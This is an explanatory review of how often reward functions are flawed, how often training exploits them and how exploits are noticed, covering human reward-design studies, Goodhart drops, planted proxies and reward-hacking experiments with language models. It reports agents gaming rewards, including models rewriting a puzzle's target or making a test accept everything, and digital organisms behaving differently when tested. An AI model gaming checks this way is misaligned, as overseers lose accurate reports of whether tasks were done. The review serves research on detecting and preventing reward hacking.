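Nobody knows exactly what a driving reward should be, so Knox and colleagues could only test for gross errors. Booth and colleagues wanted a task with a known right answer, so they used a simple game called Hungry Thirsty. It takes place on a small grid with food in one corner, water in another and some walls in between. In each of 200 steps, the agent can move one square, eat or drink. It is hungry unless it has just eaten, and it can eat only at the food and only when it isn't thirsty. Thirst returns with a 10 percent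 chance at each step and lasts until the agent drinks at the water. The goal is to spend as many steps as possible not hungry. A good agent drinks, walks to the food, eats until it gets thirsty and walks back.

A reward function for this game consists of four numbers in square brackets. They give the points for a step on which the agent is

1. hungry and thirsty,
2. hungry but not thirsty,
3. thirsty but not hungry,
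4. neither.

The stated goal translates directly into [0, 0, 1, 1], which pays one point for every step without hunger.

Thirty people from four American research universities took part: 17 doctoral students, five master's students, seven advanced undergraduates and one postdoctoral researcher. All had either used reinforcement learning in research or passed a course that covered it in depth. Each had about an hour to choose a reward function, a learning algorithm and its settings, train at least three agents and submit the best combination. They earned $40, plus $10 if their agent finished in the top ten. The first 12 participants worked on a 6×6 grid and struggled, so Booth and colleagues gave the other 18 a 4×4 grid.

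A trained agent can fail because of bad luck or a poor algorithm, even if its reward function is fine. Booth and colleagues therefore found the best policy for each submitted reward function with value iteration, which calculates the value of every situation from the rules of the game instead of learning from experience. They did the same for [0, 0, 1, 1], then ran both policies for 100 episodes and compared the number of steps without hunger. If the results matched, they counted the submitted reward function as valid for that placement of food and water.

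| Grid | Valid with food and water in adjacent corners | Valid with food and water in opposite corners |
|---|---|---|
| 6×6 | 10 of 12 (83%) | 4 of 12 (33%) |
| 4×4 | 15 of 18 (83%) | 10 of 18 (56%) |
| Both | 25 of 30 (83%) | 14 of 30 (47%) |

The participants had to write a reward function that would work wherever the food and water were, and 16 of the 30 (53 percent) failed to do so.

Participant P25 shows how a sensible person can write a bad reward function. P25 reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty is best and should get the maximum of 1, while being both is worst and should get −1. P25 thought not being thirsty was better than not being hungry, so being hungry but not thirsty got 0.3 and being thirsty but not hungry got −0.35. The resulting reward function was [−1.0, 0.3, −0.35, 1.0].

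Suppose the agent is standing at the water on the 4×4 grid, with the food in the opposite corner, nine steps away. If it keeps drinking, it is always hungry and never thirsty, and it earns 0.3 points a step. Alternatively, it can go and eat. If it is lucky and doesn't get thirsty on the way, the trip goes roughly like this:

- Walking to the food takes 9 steps at 0.3 points each, which makes 2.7.
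- The agent eats about 10 times before it gets thirsty, at 1 point each, which makes 10.
- Walking back hungry and thirsty takes 9 steps at −1 each, which makes −9.

The trip earns 3.7 points in 28 steps, less than the 8.4 points the agent would earn by drinking for the same number of steps. Most trips would go worse, since the chance of walking nine steps without getting thirsty is 0.9⁹, or 39 percent. The best policy for P25's reward function is therefore to stay at the water and drink until the episode ends, which scores zero on the true objective because the agent never eats.

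A similar rough calculation explains why some reward functions work in one layout and fail in another. Participant P23 chose [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1.0]. If the food is nine steps away, a lucky trip earns about 14 points in 28 steps, about the same as staying at the water, so the unlucky trips make drinking the better choice. If the food is three steps away, a lucky trip takes 16 steps and earns about 11.4 points, compared with 8 for drinking, and the agent is lucky nearly three times out of four. Booth and colleagues confirmed that this reward function is valid for adjacent corners and invalid for opposite ones. P23 had remarked that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty is "not the way to go", because the agent would rather collect points at the water than look for food.

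Booth and colleagues recorded what the participants said as they worked, and the transcripts suggest a common cause of the flaws. Most participants (83 percent), like P25, ranked the four states by how good each one is to be in. But a learning algorithm maximises the total reward over time, so a small reward the agent can collect at every step may be worth more than a large one that takes effort to reach. This is why the boat in CoastRunners circled its lagoon. Only 30 percent of participants mentioned anything like this trade-off.

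Every algorithm on offer could learn from the reward function [0, 0, 1, 1], yet 97 percent of participants added shaping. Participants tried about four reward functions each, and half pointed out a specific error at least once before making a change, so trial and error did catch some mistakes. It missed others partly because the food and water moved to random corners each time a participant trained a new agent. If all 12 placements were equally likely, someone who trained four agents had about a one in five chance of never seeing food and water in opposite corners, and so could miss a flaw that only appeared in that layout.

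People can also discard a good reward function through trial and error. Of the 22 participants who tried several reward functions and submitted one that worked in the easy layout, 15 (68 percent) had earlier tried one that did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms. One participant, P20, abandoned a reward function that scored 138,092 with the DDQN algorithm for one that scored 1,031. When Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 reward functions by how well agents learned from them, changing the learning rate or the discount factor almost completely reshuffled the ranking. A researcher who sees an agent do well therefore learns much more about that combination of reward function and algorithm than about the reward function itself.

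The 53 percent figure comes from one toy problem and from participants who were mostly students. They had only an hour, and professionals with months might do much better. The validity test is also stricter than the one for driving, since a reward function fails if its best policy is even slightly worse than the ideal. On the other hand, participants had a clear goal, a tiny world and a graph of the true score for every agent they trained. Designers of real systems rarely have any of these. The rate outside the laboratory could be higher or lower, and with 30 people the margin of error is wide (roughly 36 to 70 percent).

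Both studies measure flaws in reward functions, not how often agents exploit them. A reward function that favours drinking forever is harmless if the agent never discovers this, and finding out whether agents do discover such flaws requires training them. The two rates also shouldn't be averaged, because one comes from a crude test of rewards that researchers had already tuned and the other from a strict test of rewards written in an hour.

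### Language models as reward designers

Later studies with human designers have mostly looked for ways to help them. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) returned to Hungry Thirsty and had 11 practitioners choose between ready-made reward functions, with and without a score showing how well each one matched another person's preferences. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) used the same score in Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft. Practitioners who had the score while tuning their own reward functions produced more successful agents and reported a 30 percent lower mental workload. This suggests that some bad reward functions are avoidable, but it doesn't give a new estimate of how common they are.

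Language models can now tune reward functions as well. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), by researchers at Anthropic and the University of Edinburgh, compares systems in which a model writes several reward functions, trains an agent on each, and revises the best one based on the results. Claude Opus 5 wrote all the reward functions in the main comparison.

During development, some versions of the system tested each reward function before training an agent on it, by checking whether it gave a scripted expert a higher total than a robot arm moving at random. The check rejected none of roughly 600 candidates, and the researchers eventually dropped it. This result isn't comparable to the seven failures out of nine, because the check is much easier to pass. An arm moving at random achieves almost nothing, so nearly any reward for getting close to the target will score the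 expert higher. All but one or two of the driving rewards would probably pass a similar comparison between a good driver and a random one. A fairer test would compare the expert with behavior that looks like progress but isn't, such as an arm hovering over the object without picking it up.

Automated revision has the same weakness as human revision. The researchers measured how far each round's best reward function was from the task designers' hand-written one, using a distance that ignores harmless shaping. Across 40 combinations of method and robot-arm task, five rounds of revision brought the reward function significantly closer in one and moved it further away in ten. Better performance clearly did not come from converging on the hand-written reward, though moving away from that reward is not a mistake in itself, because it is an imperfect statement of the goal.

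Two of the researchers also watched 257 clips of the resulting agents and rated whether each had completed its task. For 214 of the clips, they also rated how natural the behaviour looked. Of the 75 clips with high ratings for completion, 11 (15 percent) had very low ratings for naturalness. The 15 percent isn't a rate of flawed reward functions, because the researchers chose clips to cover a range of scores and a strange movement can still complete the task. But some of the strange behaviour was clearly bad. In a simulated care task, a robot meant to scratch a patient's itch scored well but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with a force of over 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms.

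The clearest flaws were in reward functions written by people. HumanoidBench, a set of tasks for a simulated humanoid robot, comes with hand-written rewards for judging whether a robot can walk or crawl. Nine of the 67 clips from these two tasks earned more than 75 percent of the available reward, and the raters found all nine unnatural. To check that this wasn't just a result of how the agents were trained, the researchers wrote two simple control programs by hand. One made the robot hop while facing backwards and the other made it rock in place, and both earned about as much reward as the trained agents.

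## How often does training exploit a flawed reward?

Many agents never exploit the flaws in their reward functions. Some are too weak to carry out the exploit. Others never try it, and reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour the agent has already tried. Still others would learn the exploit eventually, but their designers stop training first.

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) show in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* how rarely an agent may try an exploit. They trained a small language model on maths problems and used a second language model as the judge, whose verdict on each answer was the only reward. One such judge accepted a lone "{" as correct on 63 percent of problems. But before training, only 19 of the model's 174,760 sampled answers matched any of 14 known kinds of junk that can fool a judge. At that rate, the model would write about eight junk answers in a training run of 76,800.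 In later runs with planted examples of junk, some kinds did take over, but only after being rewarded between 234 and 804 times. Three runs without planted examples showed no exploitation, even with the most easily fooled judge.

An experiment that measures P(exploited | flawed) needs a flawed reward, a separate measure of the true objective and enough training for the agent to have a chance to exploit the flaw. The best-known experiments of this kind in games and simulations date from 2018 to 2023. Newer work has extended them and corrected some of their conclusions.

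### Random rewards in small worlds

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) generated small decision problems, each with a true reward and a proxy. Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The researchers looked for a specific version of this, in which the true reward first rises and then falls as the agent gets better at maximising the proxy.

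They controlled how hard each agent optimised with a setting called optimisation pressure, written λ. At λ = 0 the agent acts at random, and at λ = 1 it follows the best possible policy for the proxy. In between, it prefers actions that lead to high proxy reward but sometimes picks others. They also rescaled each reward so that the worst policy gets 0 and the best gets 1. If J(λ) is the true reward that the agent earns at pressure λ, then

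drop = (highest J(λ) at any pressure) − J(1)

An agent whose true reward peaks at 0.7 and ends at 0.5 has a drop of 0.2. (Karwowski and colleagues call this the normalised drop height. They print the subtraction the other way round but count drops as positive.)

The researchers used four kinds of decision problems: grids to walk across, grids with a cliff that the agent can slip off, branching trees of choices, and worlds in which each action leads to a random mix of outcomes. Within each kind, they varied the size of the world, the discount factor and the share of states that carried no reward. In each world, they drew two reward functions at random and made one the true reward. They blended the two in ten different proportions to get ten proxies, some close to the true reward and others almost unrelated to it. They applied optimization pressure in two ways. This gave 30,400 data points,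 and the true reward dropped in 19.3 percent of them, or about 5,900.

A small example shows how the true reward can drop. Suppose a gardening robot has an hour to divide between weeding and watering. Its owner values a full hour of watering at 3 points and a full hour of weeding at 2, but the proxy reward swaps these values. A robot that starts out idle can increase both rewards by doing more work, and training on the proxy makes it add three minutes of weeding for every two of watering. When the hour is full, it weeds for 36 minutes and waters for 24, which is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 3 = 2.4 points to the owner. It can then raise the proxy reward only by replacing watering with weeding, so it ends up weeding for the whole hour. The true reward falls by 0.4 points to 2, a drop of 0.13 on the scale from 0 to 1.

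Karwowski and colleagues use the same idea to explain drops in true reward more generally. As long as nothing constrains the agent, improving any proxy that roughly agrees with the true reward improves the true reward too. Once the agent hits a limit, such as the end of the hour, it has to trade one thing for another, and a trade that raises the proxy may lower the true reward. This happens less often when the proxy is closer to the true reward. With harder optimisation, the agent runs into more limits, so a drop becomes more likely.

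An agent is safe if its training stops before it starts to trade true reward for proxy reward. Karwowski and colleagues derived a stopping rule for designers who know roughly how far off their proxy could be, and it prevented every drop in true reward in the experiment. But it also reduced the reward by 10 to 44 percent on average, depending on the type of environment, because it stopped many agents that could have safely continued.

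The 19.3 percent describes rewards chosen at random, so it is not an estimate for reward functions that people write. A designer's proxy could be much closer to the true reward than most of these blends, or it could be wrong exactly where an agent will optimize hardest. The count also includes any drop in true reward, however small, so losing a thousandth of the possible reward counts as much as losing all of it. It leaves out an agent that levels off at a third of the achievable true reward, though its designer would hardly be satisfied. The researchers also calculated the agents' policies from complete knowledge of each world instead of having them learn by trial and error, so no agent missed an exploit because it never tried it.

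### Nine planted flaws

Pan and colleagues' experiments are closer to ordinary practice because their agents learned from experience in detailed simulators. They used nine deliberately flawed proxy rewards. Some gave a goal too little weight, some measured the wrong quantity, and one measured traffic on only part of the road.

| Environment | Flaw in the proxy | Did true reward fall? | Suddenly? |
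|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for accelerating | No | No |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed instead of commute time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| Pandemic | Too little weight on health | No | No |
| Pandemic | No political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth flying | No | No |
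| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting | No | No |
| Insulin | Medical risk instead of cost | Yes | No |

The last two columns describe what happened as Pan and colleagues made the agents' neural networks 100 to 10,000 times larger, depending on the environment. For five of the nine proxies, agents with larger networks tended to earn more proxy reward and less true reward. In four of these, the true reward fell abruptly at a certain network size because the agent switched to a different strategy. Pan and colleagues call this a phase transition, and someone who had tested only the smaller networks would have had little warning of it. In the pandemic simulation, for example, agents with larger networks brought in restrictions much earlier than those with smaller ones. This kept hospital use and the average level of restrictions low, but it would have been unpopular because the public would have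 seen few signs of an outbreak.

Factors other than network size also affected the true reward. With one Riverraid proxy that gave too little weight to smooth flying, the true reward rose early in training but later fell, so a team that stopped early would have thought the proxy was fine. In the traffic simulation, rounding the car's acceleration to finer steps left the proxy reward about the same but lowered the true reward. In the pandemic simulation, the true reward also fell slightly when more testing gave the agent better information.

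The smooth-flying proxy has a "No" in the table, even though longer training lowered its true reward. If we count it as gamed, and also count the other Riverraid proxy because of the agents that froze their plane, the total rises from five of nine to seven.

Pan and colleagues checked how well each proxy tracked the true reward, early in training and when the agent's proxy reward was highest. In most cases the correlation was strongly positive, even for proxies that led to gaming. The clear exception was average speed at the merge. A good match between a proxy and the true reward in ordinary behaviour is therefore only weak evidence that the proxy is safe to optimise.

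Whether the insulin result counts as gaming depends on which goal one treats as the true one. Pan and colleagues imagined a patient who struggles to pay for treatment, so they made low cost the true reward and low medical risk the proxy. Larger networks made dangerously low blood sugar less likely, but used so much insulin that the patient paid more overall, even counting the hospital visits avoided. Many people would call that good treatment. Laidlaw and colleagues later used an insulin simulator with health as the true reward and cost as the proxy. The agent gamed that version too, and scored far below the base policy on the patient's health.

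Laidlaw and colleagues tested five environments, including versions of Pan's traffic and pandemic simulations. Without any safeguard, training on the proxy led to gaming in all five, judged by the median of five runs. They then kept the same flawed rewards but penalised the agent for entering situations that the base policy rarely reaches. At the best penalty strength, the agent did better than the base policy in every environment, so the rate of gaming fell from 100 percent to zero. However, finding that strength requires the true reward, and a designer who had the true reward could train on it directly.

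The 56 percent and 100 percent figures don't come from random samples of flawed rewards. Pan and colleagues built their proxies to study gaming, and Laidlaw and colleagues chose environments in which they expected it. Studies also reuse the same few simulators. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) again uses traffic, pandemic and insulin tasks, so finding gaming in all three papers is weaker evidence than finding it in three unrelated sets of tasks.

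### Telling a gaming agent from a safe one

Because sudden shifts are hard to predict, Pan and colleagues also set a detection task called Polynomaly. The detector gets a trusted policy, usually from a fairly small network that performs acceptably, and must classify another policy as acceptable or problematic without seeing the true reward. The task covers 74 policies across five of the flawed proxies, four in traffic and one in the pandemic. One of the researchers labelled the policies by their true reward and left out the ambiguous ones. Of the 74 policies, 38 (51 percent) are problematic. This percentage isn't a rate of gaming, because it depends on which network sizes the researchers trained and which policies they dropped.

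Pan and colleagues also built detectors that compared each policy with a trusted one. At regular intervals, a detector compared the probabilities the two policies gave to each action in the same situation, and rated large differences as suspicious. Pan and colleagues scored the detectors by how often a randomly chosen problematic policy was rated more suspicious than a randomly chosen acceptable one, so guessing would score 50 percent. The best result was 89 percent, on traffic passing through a bottleneck. But each of the three detectors they report in detail scored below 60 percent on at least one proxy, and one scored 45 percent on the pandemic task. A policy can differ from the trusted one because it is gaming the reward or because it is better, and comparing actions doesn't show which.

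### Atari with feedback switched off

Pan and colleagues wrote their proxies by hand, but Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, used a neural network to learn the reward. An annotator watches pairs of clips, each less than two seconds long, and picks the one that shows better play. The network, called a reward model, learns to predict these choices, and the agent trains on its predictions. Normally, the annotator keeps judging new clips as the agent improves, and these judgments are used to update the reward model. In most experiments, the annotator was a program that chose clips according to the real game score.

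The researchers then took the reward model from a successful run in each of nine games, froze it, and trained an agent on it from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agent did much worse than agents trained with continuing feedback. It found behaviour that the frozen model gave high reward but that earned few points in the game, so the predicted reward climbed during training while the real score collapsed. In the other six games (Beamrider, Breakout, Enduro, Pong, Qbert and Seaquest), freezing the model did no comparable damage.

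With continuing feedback, the annotator sees clips of the exploit once the agent relies on it and marks them as bad play, so the reward model learns to rate them lower. A frozen reward model can't learn this, so it keeps rewarding the exploit. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent gaming only with frozen reward models. With continuing feedback, the real score sometimes dropped temporarily, especially when the annotator made mistakes. Someone who inspected those agents during a drop would have counted more cases of gaming than someone who inspected them at the end.

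Ibarz and colleagues chose three of their nine games because those games are hard to explore, and the agent exploited the frozen model in exactly those three. If exploits were equally likely in all nine games, the three exploited games would match the three hard ones by chance only once in 84 times. This may be because real points are so hard to find in these games that the agent has few alternatives to exploiting the model. The rate of three in nine partly reflects the choice of games, and a set containing only games that are easy to explore might have given zero.

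Human annotators also made mistakes that the program did not. They sometimes preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be heading somewhere promising, and the agent got trapped in "repetitive and fruitless behaviors". Ibarz and colleagues discuss this as a failed attempt at shaping. It also fits the usual definition of gaming, and it happened while annotators were still giving feedback.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested the same remedy on a language model. They ran four rounds of training, and before each one they collected new preferences about the latest model's answers and retrained the reward model. Gaming tended to decrease from round to round, but for most methods the gains shrank after the third round, and a small amount of gaming remained after the fourth with every method. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because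 Wolf and colleagues updated the reward model only between rounds, so the language model could still exploit it during each round.

### Percentages of different things

| Study | Share | Out of | What counts as a case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karwowski and colleagues | 19.3% | 30,400 combinations of world, proxy and way of optimising | Any drop in true reward |
| Pan and colleagues | 56% | 9 proxies written to be flawed | Lower true reward with larger networks |
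| Laidlaw and colleagues | 100% | 5 environments chosen to study gaming | Less true reward than the base policy |
| Ibarz and colleagues | 33% | 9 games with a frozen reward model | Exploit that sharply lowers the real score |

The 33 percent figure for Atari combines the chance that a reward model has a serious flaw with the chance that the agent exploits it, because nobody knew beforehand which of the nine reward models were seriously flawed. It is therefore not strictly a value of P(exploited | flawed). None of the four figures is a share of episodes, which is what *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, 2025) measured automatically.

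Seven of nine driving rewards written by experts failed the crash test, and five of Pan's nine proxies led to lower true reward. The product of these rates, 43 percent, would estimate how often training exploits an expert's driving reward only if training exploits a typical flaw in such a reward as often as a flaw that researchers planted to study gaming. The driving teams had already tuned their rewards until their agents behaved, so the remaining flaws were probably harder for training to find.

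### The same flaw, from 0 to 96 percent

In experiments with language models, researchers can now hold a flaw in the reward fixed and vary everything else. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) uses an arithmetic puzzle in which a model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The puzzle and the test that checks the answer are in separate files, and the model can rewrite both. It can therefore solve the puzzle, change the target to something easier, or make the test accept everything. The reward depends mainly on passing the test, while the researchers separately check whether the model has solved the original puzzle.

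Only two of the eight models that the researchers trained directly with reinforcement learning began to cheat. One of these, a version of Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), ended up changing the target in about 60 percent of its answers. The researchers then had models that hadn't cheated imitate 15,599 solutions by a stronger model, fewer than 200 of which contained cheating. Reinforcement learning then led most of the larger models to exploit the flaw, and one cheated in 96 percent of its answers. Llama3.1-8B, a model of similar size, was trained on the same examples but hardly ever cheated.

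Lyu and colleagues worked out which flaws a model is likely to find by calculating how many times per training step it earns a reward for a given kind of junk. They call this number exposure. It is the number of answers per step multiplied by the share that contain the junk and the share of that junk the judge accepts. With 256 answers per step and a judge that accepts "{" 63 percent of the time, a model that writes "{" in 4 percent of its answers earns about 6.5 such rewards per step, while one that writes it in 0.3 percent earns about 0.5. In the main experiment, no kind of junk with an exposure below 1.92 came to dominate the model's answers.

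Of the 33 main runs with planted examples, 12 led to exploitation. In all 12, the kind of junk with the highest exposure took over first, but only six of the runs were taken over first by the kind the judge accepted most often. Auditing the judge alone would therefore have identified the wrong flaw in half of these runs. Exploitation occurred in 12 of the 21 runs on hard problems and in none of the 12 on easy problems. The training method compares each answer with seven others to the same problem. On an easy problem, junk is compared with several correct answers, but on a hard one it may be the only answer to earn a reward, so the model learns much more from it.

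The length of training matters as much for language models as it did for Riverraid. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded 325 training runs on programming problems with loopholes and noted the step at which gaming reached at least half of a model's attempts. Models that gamed more before training didn't necessarily reach this point sooner. Models did reach it sooner when they generated more attempts per problem, or when they started with the easy problems. Four orderings chosen with the help of a simulator delayed it by 97 percent on average, compared with four ordinary orderings of the same problems. A team that stopped training between those two points would have found widespread gaming with an ordinary ordering and much less with one chosen using the simulator.

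The timing varies by chance, even between runs with identical settings. When Deng and colleagues used five real runs to predict the typical timing in five more runs with the same settings, their predictions were off by 24 percent on average. Many experiments on gaming use five runs or fewer per setting, so some of the reported differences may be due to chance.

Outside the laboratory, training can reveal flaws that earlier checks missed. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports 305 fixes to training environments across 114 code repositories during the run, even though the developers had checked the environments beforehand. Some environments leaked answers, for example by leaving the reference solution where the agent could find it. Others were broken, with empty problem statements, so the number of fixes is not a count of exploits.

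### Do stronger agents game more?

Pan and colleagues concluded that gaming would probably get worse as models grew without countermeasures. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) gives this some theoretical support. It proves, under certain assumptions, that a sufficiently capable agent will cause a catastrophe if it maximises a proxy that leaves out too much, while some equally limited proxy is useful to a weak enough agent. More reinforcement learning also seems to encourage gaming. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compared two related DeepSeek models on the same tasks, and *EvalSafetyGap* gives their exploit rates as 0.6 percent for the original and 13.9 percent for the version with extra reinforcement learning.

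Newer results on model size are less clear. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models of different sizes to answer medical questions, with a fairly weak model awarding points from a checklist. A panel of stronger models then checked the points. Larger models gave better answers overall, but the share of newly awarded points that the panel rejected grew at a similar rate for every size. *SpecBench* (2026) found the opposite of Pan's pattern in large programming tasks. Stronger and weaker models did almost equally well on the validation tests, but the weaker ones did much worse on held-out tests. However, *SpecBench* compared finished models, which differ in much more than size.

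The findings probably disagree because an honest solution can earn the highest reward in some tasks but not in others. In Pan's merging task it can't, because parking the car on the ramp gives a higher average speed than merging, so an agent that gets better at maximising speed will eventually park. In most programming tasks a correct program passes every test, so a model that can write one has little to gain from a shortcut. Lyu and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since their model exploited the judge only on problems it could rarely solve. If the explanation is right, making an agent stronger will reduce gaming where the honest solution was too difficult, and increase it where the exploit earns more reward than the honest solution.

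## How are exploits noticed, and what is missed?

Researchers may notice an exploit by watching the agent, questioning a score that looks too good, comparing the reward with a separate measure of success, or running software that searches for suspicious episodes. Occasionally an outsider finds the exploit while repeating the work. Each method misses certain exploits, so the probability of noticing an exploit depends on what it looks like as well as on how carefully people check.

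### How much depends on watching?

Watching rollouts can expose an exploit that the reward hides completely. Irpan tells of a friend who was training a simulated robot arm to reach a point above a table. The program defined the point relative to the table, and nothing held the table in place. The arm learned to slam the table so hard that it fell over, and the target happened to land next to the end of the arm. A log of the distance between arm and target would show a success, but anyone watching would know at once that something was wrong. (Irpan heard the story second-hand and had not seen a video.)

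Many researchers seem to rely on watching their agents to notice exploits. All eight driving teams that described their methods to Knox and colleagues had designed rewards by trial and error, in which somebody looks at the agent's behaviour before changing the reward. Shihab writes that people detect gaming mainly by manual inspection or simple rules. But neither counted how many exploits researchers had caught by watching.

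Watching plays a smaller part than one might expect in the first-hand stories that Lehman and colleagues collected. Most of the accounts of gaming leave out how the researchers noticed it, but seven describe what first made somebody suspicious.

| Case | First sign of trouble | How researchers found the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Krcah's jumping creatures | Jump scores rose nearly tenfold | Watched the creatures |
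| Moriarty's robot arm | Evolution took five times as long as before | Watched the arm |
| Feldt's aircraft brake | Near-perfect results almost at once | Checked the physics simulator |
| Program repair with deleted answer files | Many perfect scores appeared suddenly | Inspected the programs |
| Ofria's digital organisms | Replication rates began to rise again | Realised that the test inputs never changed |
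| Food-and-poison networks | Successful networks had almost no connections | Analysed the networks |
| Schoenauer's rock layers | An expert found the layouts absurd | The same expert's examination |

In five of the seven cases, the first sign was an unexpected number. In two of those five, watching the behavior explained the number. Moriarty, for example, was evolving networks to move a simulated arm to a point in midair, and didn't know why this had become so slow in a new version of the simulator. The video showed the arm turning its elbow slowly away from the target and then whipping it back, so that inertia swung the whole robot around. Someone had accidentally disabled the main motor. The arm still reached its target, so a list of final successes would have looked normal.

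When researchers didn't explain how an exploit was noticed, somebody may often have simply watched. It is hard to imagine how else Karl Sims would have learned that his creatures were falling over. But these accounts are researchers' recollections of their own discoveries, in some cases more than twenty years later, for a collection of surprising stories. They show that people catch exploits by watching, but we don't know what share they catch this way.

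### How many episodes would you have to watch?

Suppose that an exploit occurs in a share p of episodes, and that a viewer picks n episodes at random and always recognises the exploit. The chance of seeing it at least once is

P(seen) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If an exploit occurs in 2 percent of episodes, someone who watches 20 episodes has a 67 percent chance (0.98²⁰) of never seeing it.

| Episodes with the exploit | Chance of seeing it in 20 viewings | Viewings needed for a 95% chance |
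|---|---|---|
| 50% | Over 99.9% | 5 |
| 10% | 88% | 29 |
| 2% | 33% | 149 |
| 0.5% | 10% | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2% | 2,995 |

For rare exploits, the number in the last column is about 3 divided by p. By the same calculation, a researcher who watches 20 episodes and sees nothing wrong can rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only exploits that occur in more than 14 percent of episodes.

Watching 149 episodes at normal speed could take 69 hours if each reached the limit used in the Qbert experiments. That limit was 100,000 frames, or about 28 minutes at Atari's 60 frames a second. People can speed up the video, but they may then miss brief exploits.

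The formula assumes that the viewer samples from all the episodes of interest. But episodes from the same training run resemble one another, because the same network produced them. The blinking-platform bug in Qbert occurred in 8 of one network's 30 test episodes, and apparently in none of the episodes from the other two runs. If a researcher watches 12 new episodes from one run chosen at random, the chance of seeing the bug is about 33 percent, since two times out of three the researcher picks a run without it. If the researcher instead watches four from each run, the chance is 71 percent.

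Choosing episodes by score can work even better. The bug raised the Qbert score from a previous record of around 24,000 to nearly a million, so the highest-scoring episode would almost certainly have contained it. This method works only for exploits that earn unusually high scores, and would do little to expose an agent that earns an ordinary score in a way the designer dislikes.

### When the exploit looks like success

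The formula also assumes that viewers know gaming when they see it. If they recognise the exploit in only a share r of the episodes that contain it, the chance becomes

P(noticed) = 1 − (1 − p × r)ⁿ

If p is 2 percent and r is 10 percent, 20 viewings give a 4 percent chance of noticing, and reaching a 95 percent chance takes about 1,500. If r is zero, the chance is zero regardless of the number of viewings.

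The food-and-poison experiment is an example of an exploit with r near zero. Lehman and colleagues describe networks that ate the food and left the poison just as if they had learned to tell the two apart, so a viewer would have seen nothing wrong even if every episode contained the exploit. The researchers became suspicious only when they looked inside the networks and found almost no connections or internal neurons. Most of the sensory input had no effect on what the networks did. Presenting food and poison in random order would also have exposed the trick of reversing the last result, because it would then have worked only about half the time.

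Whether an exploit looks normal can depend on the viewer's expertise. Schoenauer's team was delighted with its high-scoring maps of underground rock, but an expert who examined them said that nobody with "even the smallest experience in seismic data" could take them for a solution. For that expert, r was close to 1. A machine learning researcher without that training could have looked at the same maps for weeks without noticing anything wrong.

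Other problems are visible only in totals over many runs. A car that drives well but crashes once every 10 kilometres has about 200 times the crash rate of drunk American teenagers, by Knox and colleagues' rough estimate. At the 20-metre intersection in one of the driving tasks, it would crash on one crossing in 500. The other crossings might all look fine, and a viewer would need to watch about 1,500 crossings for a 95 percent chance of seeing a crash. Even then, the viewer could not tell from a single crash whether the reward function was at fault.

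### Scores that are too good

Feldt thought the aircraft-brake problem was difficult and expected evolution to need many generations to solve it. He noticed the flaw in the simulation because near-perfect controllers appeared almost at once. He first looked for a bug in the evolutionary algorithm and suspected the physics simulator only after finding none. The simulator turned out to be at fault.

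Without such an expectation, a high score such as the CoastRunners boat's looks like success. An exploit may also raise the score too little to attract attention, or raise it gradually over weeks of tuning.

Researchers can also mistake a legitimate solution for an exploit. Babak Hodjat was testing an evolutionary system on a multiplexer, a problem that involves learning which of several input signals to pass on. The system produced solutions that seemed to have too few rules to do the job. The researchers assumed that it was exploiting an error in the fitness calculation, but when they tested one of the solutions on every possible input, it was right every time. The solution relied on the fixed order in which its rules ran, so it needed fewer of them. In a trail-following experiment described in the same collection, a digital organism got a perfect score that had seemed impossible because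 it couldn't sense where the trail ended. It had evolved a way of counting its steps. Both results were legitimate, so a count that treated implausible scores as gaming would have wrongly included them.

Numbers other than the score can be just as informative. One of Irpan's co-workers was training an agent to navigate a room. Walking out of bounds ended the episode with no penalty, and staying mostly earned negative rewards, so the agent learned to leave as quickly as possible. The total reward would have improved during training, but a graph of episode length would have shown episodes getting shorter, which would be unexpected if the agent were learning to navigate.

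### A second measure of success

Comparing the reward with an independent measure is more reliable than judging whether a score seems plausible. Pan et al. and Ibarz et al. identified gaming by comparing the reward with a true reward supplied by the simulator or game. Salesforce's researchers built a summariser that got the best ROUGE score, but rejected it because its summaries were bad.

Comparing two measures fails if both have the same flaw. In the program-repair experiment, one candidate program deleted the answer files, and candidates then got full marks. A second measure that read the same files would have been useless. The deletion also made it hard to identify the program responsible, because someone who opened a high-scoring program at random would probably have found ordinary broken code.

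Designers often have no good second measure, because if they could easily measure what they really wanted, they would usually train on it. They may instead check the true objective on a few episodes at the end of training, but even a careful check of 20 episodes has a 67 percent chance of missing an exploit that occurs in 2 percent of episodes.

### Software that looks for gaming

Ofria used an automatic test to detect mutants that replicated faster than their parents, but his digital organisms evolved to stop replicating whenever they received the test's inputs. He noticed because he also measured replication in the main population, where the rate was supposed to stay constant but had started to climb. If he had looked only at the test's results, he would have concluded that it was working.

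Random inputs didn't solve the problem, because an organism that performed a speed-boosting task only half the time had a 50 percent chance of escaping detection. If ten such mutants appeared, the chance of catching all ten was about one in a thousand, and any that survived could replicate faster. A detector that determines which agents survive therefore also selects for agents it can't catch. A detector that only records behavior doesn't have this effect unless researchers use its records to choose which agents to keep.

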